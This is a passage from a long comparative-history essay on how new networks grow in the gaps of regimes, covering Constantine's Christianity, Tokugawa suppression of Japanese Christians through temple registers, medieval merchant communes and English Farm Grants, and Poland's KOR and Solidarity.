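Constantine declared himself a Christian after 312. He and his co-emperor Licinius legalized the religion throughout the empire in 313, and Constantine gave the church money, buildings and privileges for its clergy. Over the following century, Christian emperors banned sacrifices and closed temples. The Christian network took over much of the empire's ideological power, since bishops now supplied the rituals and the account of the world that emperors used to justify their rule. The state also absorbed the network, at least partly. Constantine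 called the bishops to a council at Nicaea in 325 and made its decisions binding on all Christians.

Constantine also inherited the Christians' disputes. Digeser describes how the church in Carthage split over the Donatist challenge and the church in Alexandria over the theology of Arius. In both cities, the first people accused of heresy or schism were those with closer ties to the court. Fellow Christians suspected that anyone so close to power was not a true Christian. This suspicion worked against Constantine because the court was his.

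The population was slow to become Christian after Rome officially adopted the religion. Brown (1993), in *Aspects of the Christianisation of the Roman World*, argues that Christian writers of the early fifth century invented the story of a swift end to paganism and that many modern historians still follow it. He begins with Anianus, a man in fourth-century Britain who had six silver coins stolen and asked the goddess Sulis Minerva at Bath to find the thief, "whether a gentile or a Christian". Anianus assumed that the old goddess had power over Christians too. Brown thinks that well after the authorities had forbidden pagan rites, most people in Europe and the Middle East did not yet think as Christians.

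Brown's account suggests that Christianity renewed the Roman regime in the fourth century rather than dissolving it. The idea that victory had already been won in heaven supported a new, self-confident style of imperial rule. The later history is harder to interpret. The last western emperor fell in 476, while Christian emperors ruled in Constantinople until 1453. Since both halves of the empire had the same religion, Christianity alone can't explain why one of them collapsed.

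The bargain did change who held ideological power. Emperors could summon and exile bishops, but they could not settle what Christians believed, and people who wanted guidance on that turned to other authorities. By enforcing a single creed, the emperors also strengthened the church's regional organization and communications, which helped it outlive the western empire. Constantine's successors gained a new source of legitimacy but had to share control of it, which changed the regime greatly without overthrowing it.

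### Three hundred thousand Christians in Japan

Christianity reached Japan in 1549 with the Jesuit missionary Francis Xavier. Patheos' *Destroying Japanese Christianity* stresses that he arrived when rival warlords ruled their territories like independent kings and no central authority was strong enough to keep a foreign religion out. Oda Nobunaga, the most powerful of these warlords, was fighting the great Buddhist sects and had reason to welcome their competitors. The missionaries also came with Portuguese trade, which gave their converts some indirect leverage.

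This leverage weakened as the country united. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who followed Nobunaga, ordered the missionaries out in 1587 but did nothing to enforce the order. He had 26 Christians crucified at Nagasaki in 1597, after a Spanish shipwreck set off rumours that missionaries were preparing the way for conquest. He still wanted European trade. So did Tokugawa Ieyasu, who at first accepted Christianity, according to Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT). Later the Dutch offered trade without missionaries, which removed much of the reason to tolerate Christianity.

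Nosco (1993), in *Secrecy and the Transmission of Tradition*, accepts a peak of about 300,000 Christians in Japan, perhaps 2% of the population. Other historians have suggested 450,000 to 600,000 at one time, or 760,000 converts in total, including those who later died or left. In 1614 these believers had only 137 foreign clerics and seven Japanese priests, or one for about 2,100 people. Several hundred lay helpers made up for the shortage by preaching, teaching, visiting the sick and conducting funerals. Ordinary believers also supported each other through brotherhoods, and *Neither Apostates nor Martyrs* reports the historian Kawamura's view that these were one of the main reasons for the church's quick success.

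By Stark's figures, Roman Christians did not reach 300,000 until about AD 210. When Decius began his persecution in 249, they made up about 2% of the empire's population, or a little over 1% by the lower estimate that Fousek and colleagues use. So Japanese Christians had grown in number faster, and they were a similar share of the population when their rulers turned against them. If these figures are roughly right, the Japanese movement did not fail because it was unusually small when the persecution began.

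### How the shoguns registered a whole population

At the turn of 1614, the shogunate issued an order, first drafted by a Zen abbot, to expel the missionaries. Tamamuro (2009), in *The Development of the Temple-Parishioner System*, describes its effects in Kokura, a domain on the southern island of Kyushu. Officials there seized 2,047 Christians, forced them to convert to Buddhism and demanded four certificates from each. In the first, converts swore that they had changed religion. Fellow villagers vouched for the conversion in the second, village officials in the third, and the abbot of a local temple in the fourth. Kokura had begun producing these certificates within two months of the order, and there would be more than 8,000 of them if everyone complied.

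Temple certificates began as proof that a former Christian had converted. In 1637, Christian peasants took a leading part in a revolt at Shimabara and Amakusa in Kyushu. As many as 40,000 rebels held the area for five months and beat back two attacks on their fortress before the shogun's reinforcements starved them out and beheaded the survivors. This was the only time Japanese Christians used force on a large scale. The revolt frightened the shogunate, which in 1638 ordered a temple certificate for every person in Japan.

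*Local Society and the Temple-Parishioner Relationship within the Bakufu's Governance Structure* (Tamamuro, 2001) describes the system that grew out of this order. In 1664 the shogunate told the lords to set up offices of religious investigation, and in 1671 it fixed a standard register format that officials used until 1870. A 1678 entry from Senzushima, a village of 367 people, lists one household (Riemon, aged 32; his wife, 31; their daughter Katsu, 6; and his father Chōzaemon, 60) and names the temple that vouched for each member. Officials recorded births, deaths, marriages and moves, kept the register locally and sent a one-page summary to the government.

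The shoguns did not have to pay a large staff for this work because the temples earned money from it. Temples charged for certificates, and registration tied families to them as a permanent source of income from funerals and memorial services. A law forged around 1735 and dated 1613 allowed a temple to strike a household from the register if its members missed the proper services. Temples used it to refuse certificates to people who displeased them. The Near Eastern kings Mann describes kept losing their agents to local society because the agents did better by serving themselves. Buddhist priests also served themselves, but their income depended on keeping the register going.

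The government also grouped households in fives or tens, made each group legally responsible for all its members, and offered rewards to informers. According to MLIT's *Persecution (1587–)*, officials made suspects step on a Christian image from 1629 to show that they were not believers, and registers came to carry a stamp beside the name of each person who had done so. A Japanese villager had to satisfy a priest, several neighbours and a headman more than once, whereas a Roman who bought a certificate from a commissioner in 250 had nothing more to do.

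### What survived in secret

As many as 150,000 Christians went underground during the seventeenth century. The last known priest died in 1644, and without priests the Christians lost most of the sacraments. They kept baptism, which Catholic rules allow a lay person to perform in an emergency. They worked out the dates of Christmas and Easter from the solstice and the equinox. A printed guide to contrition taught them how to seek forgiveness without a priest, and they used its prayer after stepping on holy images or attending the Buddhist funerals that the law required.

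Nosco compares prayers from separate communities with the versions the missionaries had taught. Believers who had learned the Lord's Prayer in Japanese passed it down for more than two centuries with few changes. They had learned the Ave Maria in Latin, and it turned into syllables that sounded roughly like the original but had no meaning. In one community's version of the story of Noah, God warns that a flood will come when the eyes of the temple's guardian dogs turn red, and some children paint them red as a prank.

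In 1865 a small group from Urakami, near Nagasaki, approached the French priest Bernard Petitjean in his new church and told him, "The heart of all of us here is the same as yours." Another missionary estimated that about 20,000 Christians lived in 40 to 50 communities in and around Nagasaki. Probably no more than half of the underground Christians rejoined the Catholic Church.

Officials must have known about many of the hidden Christian communities. In 1805 investigators "discovered" 5,200 Christians in four villages near Amakusa, but only after some peasants had killed a cow and offered its meat and blood before a Buddhist altar. Nosco finds it incredible that communities of this size had escaped notice. The government had not prosecuted any Christians between 1698 and 1789, and he calls it "singularly ineffective" at enforcing its ban. *Anti-Kirishitan Surveillance in Early Modern Japan*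 attributes the leniency instead to Christians becoming harder to find, the economic cost of exposing them, and the declining threat they posed. An official who uncovered a large community also had to explain why he had not noticed it before.

These two judgements are compatible, because the shoguns failed to eliminate Christianity but stopped it from growing. By 1865 the known communities had perhaps a tenth as many members as the church had at its peak, and they had not converted the country.

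### Why the hidden Christians had no leverage

Nosco (2007), in *The Experiences of Christians During the Underground Years and Thereafter*, shows how the survivors adapted to surveillance. Households were organised into groups of five, whose members were responsible for each other and expected to spy on each other. Christians moved together until they filled whole groups, and sometimes whole villages, so that the groups protected them instead. Generous bounties did not persuade people to inform on neighbours who paid their taxes and gave no trouble.

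This left the communities isolated. They had very little contact with each other, sought no converts and replaced their members only by having children. Stark's Roman Christians grew in number because they had friends outside the church, but such friendships had become dangerous in Japan. A villager who tried to convert a friend gave him a secret he could sell, and exposure threatened the whole community.

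The regime needed the hidden Christians' labour, which in principle gave them leverage. The lord of the Gotō Islands wanted farmers so badly that thousands of hidden Christians migrated there from Omura without one being exposed. But their usefulness protected them only as long as they behaved like everyone else. To threaten to withhold their taxes as Christians, they would have had to reveal their faith and coordinate with villages they hardly knew. They had no allies in the government, no trade that a lord would miss and, after Shimabara, no means of fighting. The shogunate fell in 1868 to a coalition led by samurai from powerful outlying domains. The new government persecuted Christians again, then lifted the ban in 1873, partly because Western governments objected.

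### How much the registers explain

The ability to register people may explain why Japan succeeded in suppressing Christianity where Rome failed. Decius, like the shoguns, wanted everyone to have a certificate of religious conformity, but he lacked the local record-keepers to maintain such a system. In Japan, someone with a register was supposed to notice if a household stopped attending its temple or a stranger moved in.

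The timing complicates this explanation. Japan had about 144 clergy in 1614, 33 priests in 1623 and five in 1638, when the shogunate ordered certificates for everyone. Expulsion, torture and execution had destroyed most of the church's leadership before registration covered the whole country. The registers probably served mainly to make the defeat permanent. They let the government relax for most of a century without the religion spreading again, whereas a pause in Roman persecution allowed the church to recover and recruit.

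Rome and Japan differed in other ways too, and a comparison of two cases can't separate their effects. The Tokugawa kept one policy for more than two centuries, while Decius ruled for less than two years. Japan's priests came mostly by sea, through a few ports that the government could watch, and no bishop remained to ordain more, whereas a Roman bishop could ordain a replacement in any town. A Roman emperor with perfect registers might still have failed if his successor lost interest, and the shoguns might have crushed the church with much poorer records. Registration seems to have mattered most when a government kept using it.

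### Networks that left no history

Christian history as told by the victors covers Rome at length and Japan only briefly. Believers often say that persecution strengthens the church, but they can say this only where a church has survived. *Persecution of Christians and the Growth (or Decimation) of the Church*, from the EFCA, an American evangelical denomination, quotes a correspondent who admits that persecution sometimes wipes out Christian communities and that Christians do not like to acknowledge this.

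The same selection problem affects any history of interstitial emergence. Suppose that a hundred sects had 1,000 members each in AD 40 and 99 of them died out. Such movements would nearly always fail, but a historian who studied only the survivor would find steady growth through three centuries of hostility and might conclude that they are hard to stop. Stark's 40% a decade is the growth rate of a sect that survived, so it is no guide to how a typical new sect would fare.

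Adding a famous failure such as Japan helps but doesn't solve the problem, because Japan's Christians are famous partly for surviving. If the last village had given up the faith in 1800, no villagers would have walked into Petitjean's church, and historians would know far less about what they had believed. Nosco points out that researchers learn about keepers of religious secrets only when someone breaches the secrecy. Groups that kept their secret until the last member died are missing from the lists of both successes and failures.

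## Merchant towns in medieval Europe

Kings at war needed money and merchants had it, so the merchants of medieval Europe were in a much stronger position than Japan's hidden Christians, who could not threaten to withhold anything from their rulers without exposing themselves. Between the late eleventh century and 1300, townspeople across western Europe set up their own governments, with courts, taxes and magistrates. Many bought their rights from a king in writing, and the documents survive. Historians can therefore count the towns that never gained self-rule as well as those that did, which is rarely possible for religious sects.

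### Power divided among kings, lords and bishops

No European ruler of this period had anything like a fused regime. A king might have the best claim to judge and tax, but lords had their own castles, soldiers and courts. The Church controlled most ideological power, owned a great deal of land and answered to Rome. New Rambler Review's *Inventing a State?* describes how the break-up of Charlemagne's empire divided political power and let lower-level bodies, some old and some new, assert themselves.

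The merchant towns show how a network can grow where several powers compete and none can supervise very much, but they are poor evidence about a fused regime.

The location of self-governing cities fits this account of divided power. Stasavage (2014), in *Was Weber Right?*, recorded when, if ever, 173 western European cities with at least 10,000 inhabitants by 1500 governed themselves. The 81 that did were on average 288 kilometres from the line along which the Treaty of Meersen divided the old empire in 870, compared with 573 kilometres for the 92 that never did. Princes had their capitals far from this border zone. Seaports and river ports were about equally common in both groups. Weak rule therefore seems to have mattered more than a good trading position, although the sample includes only cities that grew large, which excludes most places where trade was hopeless.

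### Oaths and unplanned republics

Townspeople often began to govern themselves by swearing an oath to help each other, unlike vassals, who swore loyalty to a lord. A self-governing town was called a commune. Historians disagree about whether trade or manufacturing first brought people back to the towns. According to Stasavage, they mostly agree that merchants then formed loose associations for self-protection, gave them fixed rules, and demanded that the local prince recognize them. The sociologist Max Weber called the result "non-legitimate domination" because the townspeople had taken authority that nobody had the right to give them.

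Self-government spread quickly. Six of Stasavage's 81 cities governed themselves before 1100, all in Italy. Another 44 followed in the twelfth century and 29 in the thirteenth, but only two after that.

The historian Chris Wickham called his 2015 book on the Italian communes *Sleepwalking into a New World* because he thinks the leading men of cities such as Milan and Pisa had little idea that they were creating a new form of government. They improvised ways to settle disputes and organize defence as older authorities failed, and many went on thinking in terms of the old hierarchy of bishops and emperors. Wickham's *The ‘feudal revolution’ and the origins of Italian city communes* compares the rise of the communes with events in the French countryside, where local lords took over powers that had belonged to kings and counts. Although historians describe the French change as a collapse and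 the Italian one as a creation, Wickham finds close parallels between them. Government over large areas broke down in both countries, around 1000 or 1050 in France and around 1100 in Italy. French lords and Italian citizens filled much the same kind of gap with very different forms of government.

Jonathan Doucette and Jørgen Møller give the Church a larger role in *The Collapse of State Power* (2020). They argue that war and natural advantages do little to explain why self-governing towns appeared before 1200, or why they appeared only in Europe. Their explanation starts with the collapse of public authority in the ninth and tenth centuries, which made room for a reform movement led by the monks of Cluny, an abbey in Burgundy. The monks wanted the Church to govern itself and to stop its clergy from buying offices and keeping wives.

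Bishops ruled many towns on behalf of a king or emperor and often opposed reform. Broadstreet's *The Monks who Made Europe*, the two researchers' own summary, explains how a campaign about clerical morals became one about government. Pious townspeople who wanted to enforce the reforms had to take power from their bishop. In Milan the archbishops were notorious for trading in offices and were also allied with the German emperor. Cluny's self-government gave the townspeople a model to copy. Doucette, in *The Roots of Urban Self-Government*, adds that the Dominican order later helped to spread self-rule.

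Stasavage's figures offer some indirect support, since 68% of the cities that gained self-rule were bishops' seats, compared with 51% of the others. But a bishop's seat was also likely to be an old and important town, so the difference could have another cause. Doucette and Møller's account is compatible with Wickham's, because a citizen could help to drive out a corrupt archbishop without intending to found a republic. It also fits Mann's theory unusually well, because a religious network produced a political one. The monks who inspired it had been trying to free the Church from lay control and did not intend to help laymen free themselves from bishops.

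### What Andover bought

English towns gained self-rule more peacefully, by paying for it. Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer (2022), in *How Merchant Towns Shaped Parliaments*, assembled a history of all 554 English towns that had a market and a trading community before the Black Death of 1348. They start from the Norman Conquest of 1066, which replaced the ruling elite and left the country with fairly uniform institutions.

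The Norman kings collected their regular income through tax farming. The king auctioned the right to collect a county's taxes, and the winner became sheriff, paid the king a fixed sum called the farm, and kept anything he collected above it. Sheriffs usually served for only three to five years, which encouraged them to take as much as they could from merchants. Many came from the royal court and knew too little about trade to judge a commercial dispute. Complaints became so strong that the king ordered an inquiry into the sheriffs in 1170.

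A town could escape the sheriff by buying a Farm Grant, which let it collect the farm itself and choose its own tax collectors, judges and market officials. Lincoln obtained the first in 1130. Andover had been worth £80 a year to the king. Under its charter of 1205, it agreed to pay £15 more to collect the money itself and another £10 to make the right permanent, for a total of £105, 31% above the old rate. The king received more money with less trouble, and the merchants got rid of the sheriff. When Bristol asked for its farm in 1283, the townspeople argued that nobody could regulate merchants as well as those who lived by trade, and that an outsider would want the job only for his own gain.

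Some towns then bought the right to keep the sheriff out altogether, or to pay the king's treasury directly. The king could take these rights back if a town failed to pay. All male citizens were supposed to choose the town's officials, and a record from Ipswich describes the town gathering in a churchyard to elect two bailiffs and four coroners. But often a council of rich men, mostly merchants, chose them instead.

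Only 90 of the 554 towns had a Farm Grant by 1348. The king gave grants to 74 of his 145 towns (51%), while lesser lords and churchmen gave them to 16 of their 409 (3.9%). Wealth does not explain the gap. Boston had the fifth-highest tax assessment of any English town in 1334, but it belonged to a lord and had fewer liberties than Grimsby, a minor royal town.

Angelucci and colleagues think the size of the owner's territory made the difference. The king had towns all over England and could not know what went on in them, so he had to delegate. A lord with a few towns could live in one of them and watch its market from his castle. Among the lesser owners, too, those with the most land (earls and archbishops) gave grants more often, while those with the least gave hardly any. Towns with similar trade and wealth gained self-rule under a distant owner but not under a close one, which is some of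 the best evidence that poor oversight creates gaps.

### From collecting taxes to sitting in Parliament

The grants covered only regular taxes. For a war, the king could ask for an extra tax from the whole kingdom, and from about 1250 he set it as a share of each person's movable goods, so someone had to find out what every merchant owned. In most towns the county officials could do this, but a town with a Farm Grant was outside their control and had its own tax officials. The king needed these towns to cooperate, and the easiest way to arrange this was to summon their representatives and bargain with all of them at once.

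By 1348 the king had summoned 64 of the 90 towns with Farm Grants (71.1%) to send their own members to Parliament, but only 66 of the other 464 (14.2%). Of the 64, 58 received the grant before the seat. Among the 39 towns with Farm Grants that had also bought restrictions on royal officials, 87.1% had seats, compared with 58.8% of the remaining 51.

Rich or well-connected towns might have obtained both grants and seats for other reasons. To test this, Angelucci and colleagues looked at towns on navigable rivers, the coast or Roman roads. Such a location made a royal town more likely to have a seat, but it made no clear difference to a town owned by a lesser lord, where merchants could rarely get a Farm Grant however good their trade was. The link between grants and seats also held when the researchers compared the poorer half of the royal towns with the richer half of the lords' towns, using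 the Normans' 1086 survey of wealth.

These tests make wealth an unlikely explanation, but the grants were not random, and the researchers accept that some unmeasured difference between the towns could still explain the results. No record survives of how sheriffs decided which towns to summon. It seems clear, though, that the towns had not schemed to get into Parliament. Medieval townspeople saw attendance more as a duty than as a prize, and the Crown did not sell seats until after the fifteenth century. In trying to collect a war tax, the king had given merchants a regular place to meet and compare grievances.

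Farm Grants had political consequences centuries later. From the sixteenth century, kings tried to control Parliament by putting friendly cliques in charge of the towns. Towns with medieval Farm Grants were 22 percentage points less likely than others to end up under strong royal influence. When civil war broke out in 1642, parliamentary records mentioned 30 towns that had raised notable numbers of volunteers against the king. They included 23% of the towns with Farm Grants and under 2% of the rest. The habit of self-government seems to have outlasted the trade that paid for it. By then, 17 of the 90 towns with Farm Grants had lost much of their trade because a harbour had silted up or a mill dam had blocked the river, but they were still more likely to raise volunteers than towns that had never had a grant.

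Still, more than three-quarters of the Farm Grant towns do not appear on the list, and townspeople were often divided. Of 194 towns with more than one member of Parliament, 80 had members on opposite sides. The towns strengthened one side in a conflict that was also about religion and the king's blunders, more than 400 years after Andover bought its charter.

In France and Spain, kings dealt with self-governing towns more successfully. They bargained separately with the few families who ran each town, giving them lucrative rights to collect taxes in return for loyalty and loans. A family with its own arrangement had little reason to join other towns in resisting the king, and the national assemblies declined. The kings thus absorbed the towns without having to abolish their institutions.

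### Why war produced parliaments in Europe and not in China

Rulers fought wars and consulted nobles all over Europe and Asia, but only European rulers added townspeople to their councils. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2023) try to explain why in *Window of Opportunity*. They list 44 Christian states that existed in 1200, covered more than 5,000 square kilometres and lasted at least another century. For each, they record when the first major town became self-governing and when townspeople who were not nobles first joined a council with power over taxes, which is their definition of a parliament.

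Of 44 states, none had a parliament before it had a commune, and seven, including Byzantium and Bulgaria, never had either. Among the other 37, states with earlier communes tended to have earlier parliaments. The median date of the first parliament is 1315 for states whose first commune dates from the eleventh century, and 1397 for those whose first commune dates from the thirteenth. Holland had a commune in the twelfth century but no parliament until 1542.

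To measure the effect of war, the researchers coded 848 conflicts between 1000 and 1599. Once a state had communes, an average of one conflict a year over the previous 25 years raised its chance of founding a parliament in any given year by 5.6 percentage points. If that chance were zero for a peaceful state, a state that kept fighting at this rate for 25 years would have about a 76% chance of founding a parliament in that time (1 − (1 − 0.056)^25).

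Cox and colleagues attribute the pattern to who collected the taxes. European kings had lost the Roman tax bureaucracy and could not afford to build another, so they relied on lords and, later, on towns. Lords and towns could ruin a war effort by delaying. According to a Spanish maxim, nobody should question the legality of the king's commands, but anyone could delay carrying them out indefinitely. Chinese emperors already had officials to collect taxes, so an emperor short of money had no reason to ask merchants for their consent. China had large cities, rich merchants and frequent wars, but its cities never became self-governing.

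The researchers do not claim to have proved that war caused parliaments. Their explanation for China is plausible but untested, because their statistics cover only Christian states. The Chinese case is less favorable to Mann's argument than the European evidence alone, because merchants there flourished under a strong bureaucracy without gaining political power. European towns also lost their leverage eventually. Cox and colleagues think this happened wherever a ruler built a central tax service and no longer needed the towns to collect for him.

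### Was trade a solvent of feudalism?

Towns gained charters and seats within the feudal order. An older dispute, mostly among Marxists, is over whether they also destroyed that order. It bears directly on Mann's idea that networks in the gaps remake the societies around them.

Marx was cautious about the power of merchants. In *Historical Facts about Merchant's Capital*, a chapter in the third volume of *Capital*, he compares the trading nations of antiquity to the gods of Epicurus, who lived in the spaces between worlds, and to the Jews "in the pores of Polish society". Such traders made money by carrying goods between peoples who produced mainly for their own use. They could grow very rich, but they did not control production at either end, and they lost their position when the peoples they served developed their own economies. Marx thought this happened to Venice, Genoa and the Dutch.

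Marx says that commerce everywhere has a "more or less dissolving influence" on the way people produce things, but that how much damage it does depends on the old order's "solidity and internal structure". The old order also determines what comes next. Trade led to more slavery in the ancient world and to capitalism in modern Europe. In India and China, where village households combined farming with spinning and weaving, English merchants made slow progress through trade. In India they also used their power as rulers to break up the villages.

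In *The Transition from Feudalism to Capitalism* (1950), the economists Paul Sweezy and Maurice Dobb debated how far trade explains the end of serfdom in western Europe. Dobb thought feudalism failed from within. Lords needed more and more money for war, retainers and display, and because manors were inefficient, the lords could get it only by demanding more from their serfs. Eventually the serfs ran away, and the lords had to rent out their land and accept money instead of forced labour.

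Sweezy replied that serfs could not run away without somewhere to go. He thought feudalism was too bound by custom to transform itself, and that the pressure to change came from towns that had grown up around long-distance trade. Town workshops made cloth and tools more cheaply than the manor could. Luxuries from the towns gave lords expensive tastes. Above all, a serf who reached a town could be free. Sweezy accepted that probably only a small proportion of serfs left, but he thought this was enough to improve conditions for those who stayed, just as employers in a poor district have to raise wages once their workers can move to a richer one.

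Dobb's best evidence came from eastern Europe, where more trade had brought peasants less freedom. From the end of the fifteenth century, landlords east of the Elbe began to grow grain for export, and they forced peasants who had been free into a harsher serfdom than before. Sweezy answered that the east had few towns where peasants could take refuge, so a lord who wanted to profit from the market could demand more work from them.

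The historian Robert Brenner took up the argument in the 1970s and sided more with Dobb. He thought Sweezy's account resembled Adam Smith's, in which trade and the division of labour lead more or less smoothly to a new economy, and that it left out the struggle between lords and peasants over land and labour. Markets grew and the Black Death made workers scarce in both eastern and western Europe, but serfdom declined in the west and tightened in the east. Brenner thought the difference depended on how well peasants in each region could organize against their lords.

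Sweezy's answer on eastern Europe undermines his own argument. If trade frees serfs near towns and enslaves peasants far from them, then trade is not what dissolves feudalism. Peasants did better where they had an alternative to obeying, whether a town to run to or a village able to resist. The evidence on how many fled is poor. The medieval historian Rodney Hilton, whom Sweezy quotes, found no adequate statistical proof that many peasants left their holdings because of intolerable oppression, which weakens both Dobb's account and Sweezy's.

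For Mann, this means that towns in the gaps of feudal society could change it, but mainly by altering the bargain between lords and the peasants who stayed in the countryside. Where lords were strong and towns few, the same trade made the old order harsher. The dates are also evidence that a new network did not simply replace an old regime. Serfdom had practically disappeared in England by the late fourteenth century, and even Dobb did not date capitalism there before the second half of the sixteenth, nearly 200 years later.

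### How merchant rulers shut out newcomers

The towns did not stay open for long. In 1287, Siena required the nine men who governed it to be merchants or people like them. In many northern cities, outgoing magistrates chose their successors. In a small sample of self-governing cities, merchants held 72% of the seats on governing councils before 1300 and nearly 60% around 1500. Craftsmen rebelled in many places during the fourteenth century, and in cities such as Ghent they won a lasting share of power. Their guilds then protected their own members and kept outsiders out, much as the merchants had done.

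Guilds existed under princes too, but in a self-governing city they made the law. A prince who lived off a city's taxes had some reason to let in newcomers who would produce more, whereas ruling guilds had a reason to exclude them because less competition meant higher profits for guild members.

Stasavage expected this to help a city at first and harm it later. Merchants who ruled themselves were safe from a greedy prince, which encouraged trade. But the best opportunities shift over time to new trades and new people, and a closed city would miss them. He tested the idea on his 173 cities between 1000 and 1800, using population growth as a stand-in for economic growth, because nothing better exists for most of this period. The simple averages look like this:

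| Years of self-rule | Observations (one city for one century) | Mean growth per century | Median growth per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 775 | 27.2% | 11.1% |
| Under 100 | 65 | 28.0% | 20.0% |
| 100 to 200 | 68 | 42.0% | 11.3% |
| 200 to 300 | 54 | 15.3% | −0.9% |
| 300 to 400 | 33 | 17.5% | 0% |
| 400 to 500 | 24 | 7.4% | 0% |

Stasavage then estimated the effect of self-rule, controlling for each city's size, location and period. In one version, a city that has governed itself for *Y* years grows faster than a city under a prince by roughly 37.3 − 0.295*Y* + 0.0004*Y*² percentage points per century. A new commune's advantage is about 37 points a century, or about 0.4 points a year. The advantage falls to about 12 points a century after 100 years and disappears after about 160. After 200 years, the commune grows about 6 points a century more slowly. In a stricter version, which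 compares each city only with itself at other times, the advantage disappears after 108 years.

A self-governing city's early lead in population can last for centuries. In Stasavage's example, two cities start with 30,000 people each, one self-governing and one not. The self-governing city peaks at about 65,000 after 250 years. The other overtakes it only after 327 years and reaches 85,000 after 500.

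The evidence that self-governing cities eventually fell behind is stronger than the evidence for when they did. In the simple averages, they did best in their second century, by which time most were already falling behind in the stricter model, although the median suggests that a few booming cities account for much of this. To check whether cities had won self-rule because they were already booming, Stasavage reran the analysis as if self-rule had begun a century earlier, and the effect shrank and mostly lost statistical significance. Self-governing cities also did not suddenly do worse after 1400, 1500 or 1600, as they should have if cannon and costly new walls had ruined them. He shows that old communes grew slowly and attributes this to closed guilds, but he had no measure of how hard it was for newcomers to enter a trade.

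English towns with Farm Grants kept a wider vote than other English towns into the nineteenth century, which may seem to point the other way. But they were open only in comparison with those other towns, and a single patron controlled many of those. Unlike the merchants of Siena, they also remained under a king and a national Parliament.

Self-government usually lasted long enough for the slowdown to matter, averaging 341 years and exceeding 500 in a quarter of the cities. By then, the cities' rulers had become an established power with its own interests to defend. In early fourteenth-century Flanders, the guilds of Bruges, Ghent and Ypres used their cities' power to stop rival cloth-makers from setting up in nearby small towns and villages. After 1349 a new count took back much of the authority of his office, and the three cities could no longer control the industry outside their walls.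 Village weavers could now work in a gap between the count and the guilds, much as the first town merchants had worked between lords and bishops.

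## Dissident movements in the communist party-states, 1945 to 1989

The communist parties that took over eastern Europe after 1945 tried to prevent divisions of power like those among kings, lords and bishops that had let medieval towns win self-rule. In each country one party ran the ministries, courts, police and army, owned most large enterprises, and controlled the newspapers, schools and trade unions. These regimes came about as close to full fusion as any large modern society has. They also had far more infrastructural power than a shogun or a Roman emperor, and they left new networks less room than any earlier regime had.

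### The claim that no gaps were left

Several theorists thought such regimes had closed the gaps for good. Hannah Arendt argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that totalitarian rulers depend on isolated people and use terror to keep them isolated. She later wrote that terror presses people together until they have no space between them in which to act. In 1956 the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski listed six features of a totalitarian dictatorship: an official ideology, a single mass party, a secret police that uses terror, a monopoly of communications, a monopoly of weapons, and central direction of the economy. The list covers all four of Mann's sources of power. In 1979 Jeane Kirkpatrick, later the US ambassador to the United Nations, pointed out that some right-wing dictatorships had become democracies, but no communist one had.

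*Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) reports that 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt in June 1953, which the authorities put down by force. The country had no more mass demonstrations for 36 years. In 1956 Hungarian workers greatly impressed Hannah Arendt by setting up councils in factories across the country within days, but Soviet troops soon crushed the revolution. New networks could evidently form almost overnight under communist rule, but none had yet overcome it.

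Mann thought that theories of totalitarianism exaggerated Soviet control, but he took the underlying problem seriously. The old empires had repeatedly built up power and then lost it to their own agents. In 1984 Mann asked whether this cycle was over, because the Soviet Union could supervise its provincial officials and had taken over means of control that elsewhere belonged to firms, churches and charities.

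Mann's description of Soviet politics explains why it might be. Dissenters in an agrarian empire could evade the state, and workers and capitalists in the West often fight each other outside it. Neither was possible in the Soviet Union, where the main contenders, which he lists as liberals, technocrats and the alliance of the military with heavy industry, were all drawn towards the top committee of the party-state. He could not decide whether this state stood above society and coerced it, or was mainly a place where the strongest groups struck compromises and then forced them on everyone else. Writing five years before the regimes of eastern Europe collapsed, he suggested that his generation might be too close to events to settle the question.

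### Poland's Church and the workers' defence committee

Poland had never fitted the totalitarian model well. Most Poles belonged to the Catholic Church, which kept its parishes, its seminaries, a university at Lublin and bishops who answered to Rome. The regime tried to take the Church over from inside. From 1946 the secret police recruited "patriot priests", concentrating on clergy who drank, had quarrelled with their bishops or had survived concentration camps. Some of these priests passed on what they heard in confession, which the police used to blackmail parishioners into informing. The shoguns had made it profitable for Buddhist priests to police their parishioners, but the Church in Poland removed priests it caught doing this.

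The other half of the network grew in the factories. Workers protested in Poznań in 1956, on the Baltic coast in 1970 and in several cities in 1976, and in the first two cases the authorities shot dozens of them. *Bricks and Bombs versus Bullets and Batons* (Junes, 2022) treats such violence as formative for whole generations of Poles. In Gdańsk in 1970, a strike committee tried to keep people inside the shipyard, fearing that a riot in town would give the government an excuse to attack. Having learned from the violence, later organizers told strikers to occupy the plant, post their own guards, and prevent theft and damage.

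In September 1976, fourteen people in Poland, most of them intellectuals, founded the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR) to help workers whom the authorities had beaten, jailed or dismissed after that summer's strikes. KOR raised money for their families, found them lawyers, and published its own members' names and addresses. Publishing these details gave up the protection of secrecy, but it left informers less to discover and showed workers in trouble whom to ask for help. KOR's supporters also produced *Robotnik* ("The Worker"), an uncensored paper in which workers in one town could read what others had done elsewhere. KOR connected workers and intellectuals, whom the regime had until then been able to face separately. Workers had mostly stayed out of the student protests of 1968, and intellectuals out of the strikes of 1970.

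### Ten million members

In August 1980, workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk struck after managers dismissed a crane operator, Anna Walentynowicz. They won a pay rise within days and almost ended the strike, but continued it to support smaller plants that had struck in solidarity with them. A joint committee soon represented hundreds of workplaces. Its first demand was unions independent of the party, and on 31 August the government agreed.

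The new union, Solidarity, had roughly ten million members by 1981. One estimate is 26.5% of Poles, or 9.5 million people in a country of about 36 million. Perhaps a million members also belonged to the ruling party. Solidarity organized by region instead of by trade, so shipbuilders, nurses and teachers in the same area bargained together.

Solidarity's leverage was labour, and it was greater because the state held both economic and political power. The Polish state owned the shipyards, mines and railways and also set the price of meat, so workers in every industry had the same opponent, and any large strike challenged the government rather than a single private owner. Unlike Japan's hidden Christians, Solidarity's members were in the open, and there were too many of them to dismiss.

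This was not enough to protect the union from the army. On 13 December 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law. His government cut the telephone lines, interned about 10,000 people over the following year, and sent troops and riot police to break the strikes. Police killed nine miners at the Wujek colliery in Katowice. The government banned Solidarity in 1982, and most of its public organization disappeared. A much smaller network survived underground with money and equipment from the West. Its members printed newspapers, collected dues and met in churches. One of its leaders, Zbigniew Bujak, avoided arrest until 1986.

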